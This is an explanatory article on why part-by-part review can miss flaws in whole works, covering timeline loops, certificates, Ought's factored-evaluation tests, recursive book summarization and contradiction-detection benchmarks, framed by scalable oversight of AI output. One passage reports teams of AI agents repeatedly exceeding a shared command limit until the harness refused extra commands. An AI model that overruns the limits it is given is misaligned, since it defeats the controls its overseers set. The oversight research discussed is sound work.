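# Judging whether a large work holds together: novels, codebases, plans and strategies

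## How can every part pass while the whole fails?

Large works have qualities that none of their parts has alone. A novel has an arc, a codebase (the full source text of a program) has an architecture, and a long-term strategy is more or less coherent. People usually judge such works in pieces. An editor reads chapter by chapter, programmers review one change at a time, and a planning department signs off a plan section by section. This saves labour and often works well. But a work can pass this kind of review and still fail as a whole, because two sound chapters may contradict each other, and a component that meets its specification may still clash with another. Editors, engineers, accident investigators, examiners and managers have all met this problem. People who supervise AI systems now face it too, because those systems can write more text and code than any one person can read.

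A *global property* is a quality of a whole work that a judge cannot determine by assessing its parts one at a time. In a *local check*, a judge looks at one part, or a few neighbouring parts, without the rest of the work. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in complicated ways, and says that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to work out how the whole behaves. He concludes that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". Everything about the whole follows from the parts and their relations, but a judge who sees the parts separately does not see those relations.

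### Four kinds of global property

Global properties differ a good deal in how hard they are to check, and it helps to keep four kinds apart.

*Consistency between distant parts* is the easiest to picture. Chapter 2 of a novel mentions the death of the heroine's brother, and in chapter 31 he comes to dinner. Two judges who each read one of these chapters will pass both. Once somebody sets the two sentences side by side, anyone can see the fault. The pair of sentences is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that proves a flaw, and nearly all the labour lies in finding it. (Strictly, the judge also needs to know that no chapter in between explains the brother's return, so even this witness leans a little on the rest of the book.)

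With *totals and shared resources*, the fault need not lie in any pair of items. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gives the example of two agents who share a budget of 10 and each spend 6. Each agent sees its own spend as within the limit, but the total is 12. Heng also observed this in teams of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan and issue commands on their own. On a task from the benchmark TeamBench, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded it in all five trials, by a factor of about three, although no single command was a mistake. When the agents could see a live count, they still overspent in four trials out of five. The overspending stopped only when the surrounding software kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five trials per condition is very few, and the paper is a single-author company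 preprint, but the arithmetic of individually acceptable spends exceeding a shared limit does not depend on the experiment. The witness that proves such a failure is not always short, since proving a breach of a 20-command limit takes a list of 21 commands.

*Structure* is the order and proportion of a work's parts and the ways they depend on each other, as in the arc of a novel or the architecture of a program. Shuffling a novel's chapters destroys the arc without changing a sentence within any chapter. Some structural faults can be proved from a small piece of the work. For example, if a program's design forbids one module to rely on another, a single line of code can prove the violation. When the middle third of a novel sags, however, a critic can point to the place but can't prove the fault from any one sentence in it.

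Finally, a work can fail on *fit to purpose*. A plan can be consistent, within budget and well organized, and still aim at the wrong thing. To see this, a judge must compare the work with something outside it, such as the client's need or a rival's likely response. Omissions are also failures of fit. When reviewers divide a plan among themselves, they cover the sections that exist, and nobody is assigned to look for missing ones.

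### The timeline that no partial check can fault

Some contradictions appear only when more than two statements are combined. Suppose chapter 3 of a novel puts the wedding before the fire, chapter 11 puts the fire before the trial, chapter 19 puts the trial before the flood, and chapter 30 puts the flood before the wedding. Any three of these statements can be true together, but all four cannot.

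The example works at any length. With n events, the n statements are that E1 comes before E2, E2 before E3, and so on up to En, and that En comes before E1. Together they imply that E1 comes before itself. If any one statement is removed, the rest are consistent. Without "E5 before E6", for example, the story can start at E6, run on to En, continue with E1 and finish at E5. So even a careful judge who receives fewer than all n statements cannot find a contradiction. Logicians call the same pattern the Liar cycle, which *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) writes as a ring of equations: x1 = x2, x2 = x3, and so on, closing with xn = not x1. Any n − 1 of these equations have a solution, but the full set has none.

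Checking larger groups does not solve the problem. A long novel might easily yield 2,000 facts, which form 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.33 billion triples (2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 ÷ 6). At one second per triple, a judge would need about 42 years of nonstop checking and would still miss the loop of wedding, fire, trial and flood. There are about 665 billion groups of four, and checking them all would still miss a loop of five. Heng states the general result that for every group size k, some set of constraints cannot all hold together even though any k of them can.

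*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the parallel point about claims in ordinary language. Its extreme case is a chain in which each claim makes an item either the same as the one before it or the opposite, and a final claim links the last item back to the first. Switching any one claim between "same" and "opposite" turns a consistent set into an inconsistent one, or the reverse, so a judge cannot safely leave any claim out.

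The loop is still easy to find for someone who has all the statements at once. A standard algorithm called topological sort will find it in time roughly proportional to the length of the list. A judge who sees only part of the list misses the loop because they lack context, which better reasoning can't supply.

### Dates as a certificate

The remedy is to give every event a date. Checking "the fire before the trial" then means comparing two numbers, which a judge can do without knowing any of the other 1,999 statements. The whole work takes two thousand small checks instead of billions. Extra information about the whole that lets a judge check each part separately is called a *certificate*.

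Dates work as a certificate because suitable dates exist exactly when the timeline is consistent. If the statements contain a loop, the dates would have to satisfy d1 < d2 < … < dn < d1, which is impossible, so any choice of dates will fail the check for at least one statement. If there is no loop, at least one event has nothing before it, because otherwise we could keep stepping back to earlier events until we reached one we had already visited, and that would be a loop. We can give this event the date 1 and remove it from the list. Among the remaining events there is again one with nothing before it, which gets the date 2. When we have dated every event this way, every statement holds. The dates only have to respect the order of events and need not match any calendar in the book.

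Computer scientists call this device local certification. Feuilloley's *Introduction to local certification* (2019) begins with a network of machines, each in contact only with its neighbours, that must jointly accept the network if it forms a line and reject it if it forms a closed ring. A machine in the middle of a long line has two neighbours, as does every machine in a ring, so without more information no rule can accept every line and reject every ring. If each machine also receives a number that is supposed to be its distance from one end of the line, it can compare that number with its neighbours' numbers. The correct distances will pass every comparison in a line, but any set of numbers given to a ring will fail at least one, and a machine that finds a mismatch will reject the network.

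The formal definition requires that some set of labels satisfies every machine when the network is correct, and that every set of labels is rejected by at least one machine when it is incorrect. The second condition matters most for supervision, because it lets the labels come from an untrusted source. An author or AI system can't get a faulty timeline to pass by inventing dates for it. Feuilloley contrasts certificates with *advice*, labels that the machines use without verifying.

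### Which properties have one, and who checks it

A total can also have a certificate that judges check one part at a time. The parts of the work form a tree, like budget items under headings, and each part is labeled with the total for itself and everything beneath it. One judge per part confirms that its figure equals its own amount plus the figures directly below, and the judge at the top also compares the final figure with the limit. Bookkeepers do this with subtotals. In software architecture, layer numbers can serve the same purpose as dates. If every module has a number and may depend only on modules with lower numbers, a reviewer can check each dependency separately, and any circular dependency will fail at least one check.

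Feuilloley reports that, in principle, every property of a network has a certificate, because each machine can be given a complete map of the network. Each machine checks that its neighbours hold the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings, then works out the answer from the map. But the map can grow with the square of the network's size, while the number of digits in a distance label grows only with the logarithm. For some properties, no certificate can be much smaller than the map. For example, to certify that two clusters joined by a long path are identical, the labels along the path must in effect carry the map of a whole cluster. Feuilloley suggests using the size of the smallest certificate as a rough measure of how local a property is.

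For written works, the full map would mean giving every judge a complete account of the book, which would lose most of the saving. It is hard to see what could do for a novel's arc what dates do for its chronology. A synopsis comes closest. A judge can check each chapter against its lines in the synopsis, but a perfect match shows only that the synopsis is accurate. Someone must still judge whether the story as a whole rises and resolves as it should, though reading two pages instead of four hundred is a real gain if the synopsis preserves the arc. Fit to purpose is even harder to certify, because part of what a certificate would have to describe lies outside the work.

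Even good dates leave a gap, because the proof covers only a list of statements that somebody has to extract from the novel. If the extractor misses the line in chapter 30 about the flood, the other three statements still pass. Some of this checking is again local, because a reader with chapter 30 and the table of dates can check whether the two disagree. But the method then needs a reader for every passage, and all the readers must use the same table. An author's timeline that nobody has compared with the text is advice in Feuilloley's sense.

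Names cause further trouble because a reader has to decide whether "the fire" in chapter 3 is "the blaze" in chapter 11. Each match in a chain can look right even when the chain as a whole treats two different events as one. Heng looked for this fault in 45 public networks of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies connected by "same as" links between their terms. In 23 of the networks, a chain of links merged terms that one vocabulary keeps distinct, and no check of just two vocabularies could have revealed the error.

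### When judging by parts is safe

Judging a work by its parts often succeeds, and Simon's paper best explains why. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock were defective and clicked whenever a dial reached its correct setting, the average would fall to 500. Each click shows that one dial is right, however the others are set. When the parts of a work can be judged independently like this, judging the whole at once would waste effort.

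Most works don't divide into fully independent parts. Simon's idea of *near-decomposability* describes systems whose parts interact, but only weakly. One example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has its own temperature. After some hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building.

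Simon was writing about how systems behave and how people can describe them, but his two propositions also give a usable condition for judging. A judge can safely assess a part alone if the other parts affect it weakly, or affect it only through a few summary figures that the judge also has. A cookbook comes close to meeting this condition, as does a program whose modules communicate through narrow interfaces. A detective novel fails it because a remark in chapter 2 may decide what chapter 30 means. Simon counted a book as a hierarchy of chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences, but a table of contents is no evidence that the chapters interact weakly. He also noted that an outline has no place for relations between details in different parts, and that people who work from outlines tend to lose them. In his building example, the heat that leaks between rooms is negligible over an hour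 but determines their temperatures over a week. Small mismatches between the parts of a ten-year plan may add up in the same way.

Heng restates a theorem from database research that pairwise checks are guaranteed to establish consistency exactly when the overlaps between the parts form a tree, a pattern without closed circuits. This condition depends on the shape of the links, not their strength. A chain of planner, coder and tester meets it, but the looped timeline does not, and neither do three teams that each share an interface with the other two. Pairwise checks can still be enough without a tree if the problem has special structure. For example, by Helly's theorem, if each of 2,000 people is free for one unbroken stretch of a day and every two of the stretches overlap, then all 2,000 share a free moment. But the theorem requires checking larger groups as the number of dimensions rises,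 and every event in a timeline adds a dimension, so it doesn't help with timelines.

A *holistic judgment*, one overall verdict by a judge who has taken in the whole work, is not always better where parts interact. In an experiment by He and colleagues, language models were given sets of about 30 claims that contained contradictions and had to find the largest consistent subset. In one condition, the model saw everything and answered once. In the other, a procedure called QXR had the model check whether the set was consistent. If it wasn't, the model checked smaller and smaller groups until a minimal conflicting group remained. QXR then removed a claim and started again. Two halves of a set can each pass when the conflict is between claims in different halves, so QXR tests one half with the other kept in view as background.

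Models that answered only once tended to reject too many valid claims. On sets built from the fact-checking collection VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57 percent of the valid claims in a single pass and 97 percent with QXR. QXR also did better in 17 of 19 comparisons across three collections, on a score that combines how many valid claims a model kept with how few bad ones it let through. This is limited evidence for working piece by piece. The contradictions in the VitaminC sets were all simple pairs, 30 claims is far fewer than a book contains, and QXR still needs a verdict on the whole, because it always starts by asking about the entire set and then narrows down the answer.

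### Scalable oversight and factored cognition

AI safety researchers came to these questions through *scalable oversight*, their name for methods of supervising AI work that is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two early proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, as splitting a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine. Another proposal, debate, has AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Everything above about loops and totals applies directly to *factored evaluation*, which combines the verdicts of judges who each see only a small piece of a work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether such proposals work for loosely defined research tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from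 Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these protocols in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

The nonprofit Ought chose to work with small contexts despite how much they hide, and its *Factored Cognition* explains the choice with a thought experiment. In it, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and, in the next round, 100 assistants of their own. Factored cognition is the attempt to solve hard problems this way, by combining many small and mostly independent contributions from people who do not know the big picture. Ought kept the contributions small because it wanted machine learning to support deliberation, which requires examples of deliberation to learn from. The only concrete way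 it knew to get them was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. It could then train a system to imitate the steps and apply that system repeatedly. Safety was another reason, since a harmful conclusion would have to pass through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought did not know how much of a problem would be preserved when divided this way, and it went on to test this with people who judged arguments about film reviews.

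## What happened when people judged a text from its fragments?

Ought reported its test in January 2020. In each trial, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated that opinion as the correct answer. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a tree with the claim at the top, a few supporting subclaims below it, and quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine the argument with other quotations.

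Each judge saw a single step of the tree, without the review or the other steps, and answered with a probability. At the top step, the judge estimated how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true. At a lower step, the judge saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and estimated how likely that subclaim was. This is stricter than debate, where the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

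### The weakest link

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their answers was above a chosen threshold. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent, so the step passes if the threshold is lower than that. A very low percentile gives the most sceptical judge something close to a veto.

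The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments, some of them on simpler versions of the trees. At depth 0 people saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 they also saw subclaims between the claim and the quotations. People who saw only the claim were guessing, and in a forced choice they got 20 of 51 right.

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, and 10 of them were true, which is a precision of 0.91. But it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42. Its verdict was right for 34 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.69. Ought chose the percentile and threshold behind these figures after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. Other settings did worse:

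| Percentile of judges' answers | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim unread would have been right for 25 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.51. Ought also fitted the settings at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, and reached 0.55. The result in the last row of the table is therefore no better than guessing with fitted settings. The experiment also did not show that the layer of subclaims helped, since depth 1 reached 0.65 and some depth-2 judges had more text to go on.

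Stray low answers from individual judges may explain much of the lost recall, which would then have little to do with fragments. With the first row's settings, a step fails if practically any of its judges answers below 23 percent, and a depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average (1,552 ÷ 49). If each judgment had an independent 2.7 percent chance of being a stray low answer, a sound tree would pass about 42 percent of the time (0.973³² ≈ 0.42), which is the recall Ought found. But stray answers can't explain the whole result. If they were the only reason trees failed, false claims would have passed as often as true ones, and only 1 of the 25 did.

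### Why the judges went wrong

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Ought also went through these errors one by one.

One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these lines may well picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from remarks scattered through the review, such as that one of them is a college graduate. But the rebuttals were limited to about 200 characters. Ought says a slightly longer quotation would sometimes have corrected a misleading one, but in other cases the necessary context was spread across the entire review, perhaps 5,000 characters.

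In 8 of the 9 false positives, the judges overlooked missing evidence. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges saw the claim and subclaims, so they could have noticed this gap without reading the review. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no passage in the review could show that evidence was missing.

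True claims failed for other reasons. Ought gives the example of a review paragraph about Ruth, the heroine of a film, who meets an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert would struggle to find a short quotation to prove that the reviewer liked it.

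Small context caused the errors about the activists and Ruth, but Ought's lists don't support blaming it for most of the errors. Ought cites ambiguous or indirect evidence in 3 of the false positives and 6 of the false negatives. In all but one of these nine trees, it also cites another problem, such as an overly complex step, a badly chosen rebuttal, or a root claim whose truth was debatable. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false negatives.

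Ought answered that larger trees would leave room for indirect evidence, and that rebuttals written as claims with their own quotations would let the second expert name a gap. It had tried neither fix and said it could not be confident that they would work. Owain_Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A commenter, Wei Dai, found them not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Nobody replied there, and it is hard to find any later test of either fix with judges who each see one step.

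### A novel as a tree of summaries

A film review is about a page long, but Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried the same approach on entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an experiment in scalable oversight at the AI company OpenAI. They used GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13 neighbours, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three rounds of merging. For passages later in the book, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

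People trained the model one summary at a time. They first wrote examples for it to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries it had produced, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. The raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given for that step, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If a passage summary had turned an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal, a rater one level up would have had to count the proposal as correct. Working this way saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took a rater over 12 hours and summarizing it another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

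For the final test, Wu and colleagues did pay people to read whole books. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads and assigned two readers to each. Each reader wrote a summary and then rated the model's summaries and the other reader's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5, but on average the model's summaries scored significantly lower than the human ones.

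The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Part of the drop may come from a change in the standard raters applied, since the final raters knew the book and the earlier ones knew only the input to one step. Either way, high ratings for the separate tasks did not mean the summary of the book was good.

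Wu and colleagues say that the summaries lack coherence and often read like lists of events. Raters complained most often that the model confused characters. In one summary of *In an Instant*, a novel narrated by a dead girl, a character called Mo dies in a crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Other summaries missed the point of the book, including one of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

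Only some of these faults are clearly due to small context. In the dance example above, from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small details across a book hint at growing love or resentment. Every summarizer can be right to omit details too minor for a chapter summary, and the theme is still lost. Better raters at each step would not restore the theme, because no step contains a mistake.

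Other weaknesses came from the training and the tree. Raters agreed less with each other when they worked from less coherent summaries, so poor summaries low in the tree made judgments higher up less consistent. Wu and colleagues thought that more training at the top level might in theory fix the incoherence. But a model trained only on the opening section of each book, with a single round of merging, did about as well on whole books as one trained on full trees. The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it, and the team had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

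The model's summaries of nonfiction books also tended to get higher ratings. The six nonfiction titles among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. That fits Simon's idea of near-decomposability if the chapters of a nonfiction book depend less on each other than those of a novel, but six books are weak evidence.

### Consulting the original

Researchers kept using the method after GPT-3. *BooookScore* (2023) compared merging summaries in a tree with keeping one running summary and updating it after each chunk of the book. Merging produced more coherent summaries, though possibly with less detail. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used both procedures for books that exceeded a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

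Wu and colleagues wanted raters to be able to consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because of the short context window and the added complexity. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something similar with models instead of human raters. They warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support. When they added relevant material from the original document to the merging steps, the Llama 3.1 models consistently did better than with plain merging, on both legal and narrative texts. So some of the errors of plain merging can be corrected without anyone taking in the whole book at once.

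### Separating the causes

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a formula for keeping the causes of failure apart. Suppose workers each read one chunk of a text and pass on a note, and a manager combines the notes into an answer. The final score, as a fraction of the ideal score, is a product of three ratios:

- *Task*: the score with perfect notes and a perfect manager, divided by the ideal score.
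- *Aggregation*: the score with perfect notes and the actual manager, divided by the score with perfect notes and a perfect manager.
- *Model*: the score with the actual notes and the actual manager, divided by the score with perfect notes and the actual manager.

When we multiply the three ratios, the intermediate scores cancel. The task ratio measures the harm that small context does even when nobody makes a mistake. It also depends on what the workers have to write down. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, with 1 and 9 in one chunk and 2 and 8 in another. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in their chunk, the manager receives 9 and 8 and cannot recover the answer, which is 2. If each reports the two smallest, the manager can. Ought's 200-character quotations also restricted what workers could report, and a less restrictive format would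 have let some of the failed trees succeed.

Neither Ought nor OpenAI measured the three ratios. Ought did not have ordinary participants read the full review and judge the same claims, so nobody knows how often such readers would also have disagreed with the expert.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, splitting a text must work better than giving it all to a single reader, provided that the single reader's loss grows more than proportionally with length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. Whether a reader's loss grows that fast has to be tested by experiment. In their tests, models of the GPT-4o generation got rapidly worse at looking up values once the input passed some tens of thousands of tokens, and weaker models working on chunks often beat a stronger one that read everything. Not all newer models follow this pattern. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can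 tell faithful summaries of novels from faulty ones. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and faulty summaries, so guessing scores 0.5. DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.785 on texts of about 16,000 tokens and 0.83 on texts of about 100,000.

### Checking long summaries in pieces

Checking a text against a short passage can be more accurate than checking it against the whole book when the relevant facts are local. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models read whole novels, about 101,000 tokens long on average, and write short summaries in answer to questions. GPT-4o then checked whether the novel supported each sentence. When given only the 4,000-token passage on which the question was based, it agreed with experts 91.6 percent of the time. A related method that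 also used GPT-4o, but with the full book, agreed with experts 52.9 percent of the time. Crowd workers who used the passage agreed with experts 67.8 percent of the time.

However, the design favoured the passage because Deng and colleagues wrote every question from a single passage. Experts confirmed that the passage contained the answer for 98.2 percent of the questions, so the rest of the book was mostly a distraction. Such a test would not cover a theme that no passage states, like the slow growth of resentment. Anyone who scores a novel from its summaries depends on the summaries having kept such details.

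*LongNovel* compares piecewise and whole checking more directly. For the piecewise check, a program cut each summary into 75-character segments and matched each segment with a stretch of the novel. It accepted the summary only if every segment passed, the same weakest-link rule that Ought used. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-v3 scored 0.67 when it read everything at once and 0.50, the level of chance, with the piecewise check. GPT-5.2-chat went from 0.74 to 0.75, a difference that means little with only 100 summaries at that length.

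*LongNovel* attributes the contrast to errors that add up as the number of decisions grows. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound segments, and the errors are independent, a sound summary of 20 segments passes 36 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 percent, it passes 82 percent.

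## Who finds the contradictions in a long story?

A *plot hole* is an inconsistency that breaks the logic of a story's world. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) lists several kinds: a character acts against established motives, something impossible happens, a storyline is abandoned, or the story gets a fact about the real world wrong. In the film *Titanic*, for example, Jack mentions fishing in a lake that did not exist until five years after the ship sank. The paper concentrates on the *continuity error*, a statement that contradicts what the rest of the story establishes, and treats out-of-character behaviour and impossible events as special cases of it.

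Their formal definition takes F to be the set of statements that are true in a story f. A statement φ in F is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F without φ) ⟹ isTrue(f, not φ),

which means that everything else in the story implies that φ is false. This covers more than clashing pairs. In the looped timeline of wedding, fire, trial and flood, any three of the statements imply that the fourth is false. The definition also leaves open which statement is the mistake, since all four meet it equally well. Readers tend to blame whichever comes last.

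A fuller version of the definition adds the beliefs that readers bring to a story. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters try to find out what Kane meant by his last word, "Rosebud", but he seems to have died alone, so who heard it? The film never states that nobody hears the words of a man who dies alone. Viewers supply that themselves. (A butler later says that he did hear it, and a viewer who misses his remark will see a plot hole that isn't there.)

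### Moving Watson's wound

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether language models can find continuity errors by planting errors in stories, so that they knew where each one was. They illustrate their procedure with Sherlock Holmes. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the arm in one book and in the leg in another, and the procedure deliberately creates the same kind of mistake.

A language model first divides a story into three acts and lists facts established in the first, such as that Watson's left arm is injured. It keeps facts of moderate importance, because changing a trivial one might alter nothing later and changing a central one would wreck the story. The model then rewrites the whole story with one of these facts changed, such as by moving Watson's wound to his left knee. Finally, a program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so Watson holds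 his left arm stiffly in act one but nurses a wounded knee in act two.

The rewritten acts often don't conflict with the first one, so the stories are filtered twice. A model checks the changed lines five times, and a story is kept only if the model calls them an error at least four times. At least three people then read each remaining story, and a majority must agree that the error is real. The finished benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 stories with a planted error and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

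A checker has to say whether a story contains an error and, if so, point to the sentences on both sides of the contradiction. On the location score, it earns credit for correctly passing a sound story or for identifying at least one correct sentence on each side of the contradiction in a flawed one. A checker that always answers "no error" therefore scores about 0.5 without reading the stories. Ahuja and colleagues built a second set of 200 fairy tales, each 1,200 to 4,000 words long.

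| Checker | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: location | Longer stories: accuracy | Longer stories: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of sentences | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Student readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

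### Why comparing pairs of sentences fails

The checker in the first row is a small language model trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. It checked every ordered pair of sentences in a story and reported an error if it found any contradiction. On the short stories, it caught all the planted errors, but only because it flagged nearly every story, including sound ones.

One reason is the number of pairs. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs (40 × 39). Even if the model wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of them, and its mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 99 percent of stories that have no contradictions (1 − 0.997¹⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99). Accumulating false alarms also hurt the segment-by-segment check in *LongNovel*, but here the number of decisions grows with the square of the story's length.

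Missing context is a separate source of error. Ahuja and colleagues stress that statements that agree within the story can look contradictory when a judge sees only the two of them. For example, "The house was empty" and "the house was full of guests" can both be true if a week has passed or there are two houses. A model that compared sentences better would make fewer careless mistakes, but it would still lack this context.

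Given each short story whole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the students. On the longer stories, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.56. The best model on those stories, o1, did somewhat better than chance at detecting whether an error existed, but its location score of 0.53 was barely above the 0.51 for always answering "no error". Four thousand words is the length of one chapter of a novel. These models date from early 2025 or before, though, and more recent tests better show what models can find across long distances.

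### Claims about whole books

For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues used unaltered novels and asked people who had read them to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. One true claim about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup* is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, cannot reverse engineer a certain portal. In the resulting benchmark, NoCha, a model receives the full text and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. A model that always answers "true" scores zero, and one that guesses scores 25 percent.

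*One Thousand and One Pairs* tested ten models on 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 recent novels. GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8 percent of the pairs right, and no model with openly available weights beat guessing. Human readers of the books found the task easy. The largest share of the pairs can only be verified by reasoning over the entire book, and models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle. So in 2024, models had more trouble combining what a long text says in many places than finding one sentence in it. Those scores are two years old and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

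### Human readers miss them too

Nine undergraduate English majors set the human standard on FlawedFictions. In stories about two pages long, they found only 64 percent of the planted errors, though they were right 84 percent of the time when they said a story contained an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 83 percent but raised more false alarms. According to Ahuja and colleagues, people mostly overlooked details, while the models misread characters' motives, were wrong about who was alive, or treated magic in fairy tales as an error.

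Psychologists had documented such oversights long before. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, asked people to read short expository texts that contained contradictions. Many missed a contradiction and still rated their understanding as high, even though they knew to look for contradictions and the conflicting statements were in neighbouring sentences. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave school students short paragraphs to read. One stated that superconductivity had only been achieved by cooling materials, and later that it had been achieved by heating them. Many students didn't notice the contradiction. When they recalled the paragraph, some left out the second statement or changed it to fit the first. Otero and Kintsch suggest that readers give too much weight to what they read first and suppress what conflicts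 with it.

The two experiments show that someone can have both halves of a contradiction in view and fail to notice it. Neither used novels, so we can't infer from them how many errors a reader of a novel will miss.

A more recent comparison tested hurried readers, so it is weak evidence of what a careful copy editor would find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had a language model write 200 stories with five planted errors each, then paid two professional web novelists a dollar per story to find them. The novelists found 17.1 percent of the errors according to the paper's text and 13.9 percent according to its table of results, while an automated checker found 55 percent. But the novelists finished all 200 stories within two days. If they worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes for each story, including the time to copy out both conflicting passages and explain every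 error.

### Errors per ten thousand words

The same checker is part of ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues' benchmark of how often models contradict themselves when they write. Most of its 2,000 prompts ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker, which runs on the model o4-mini, collects suspicious passages under five headings, such as timeline and characterization. It then compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of any contradiction it reports. Selecting passages first means it makes far fewer comparisons than a check of every sentence pair. On the planted errors, 88 percent of its reports were correct. It would still miss a contradiction formed by a loop of four statements in which no two conflict.

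The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had the lowest, at 0.11, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.52. The weakest systems scored above 3. The most common contradictions were in facts and details, and in the timeline.

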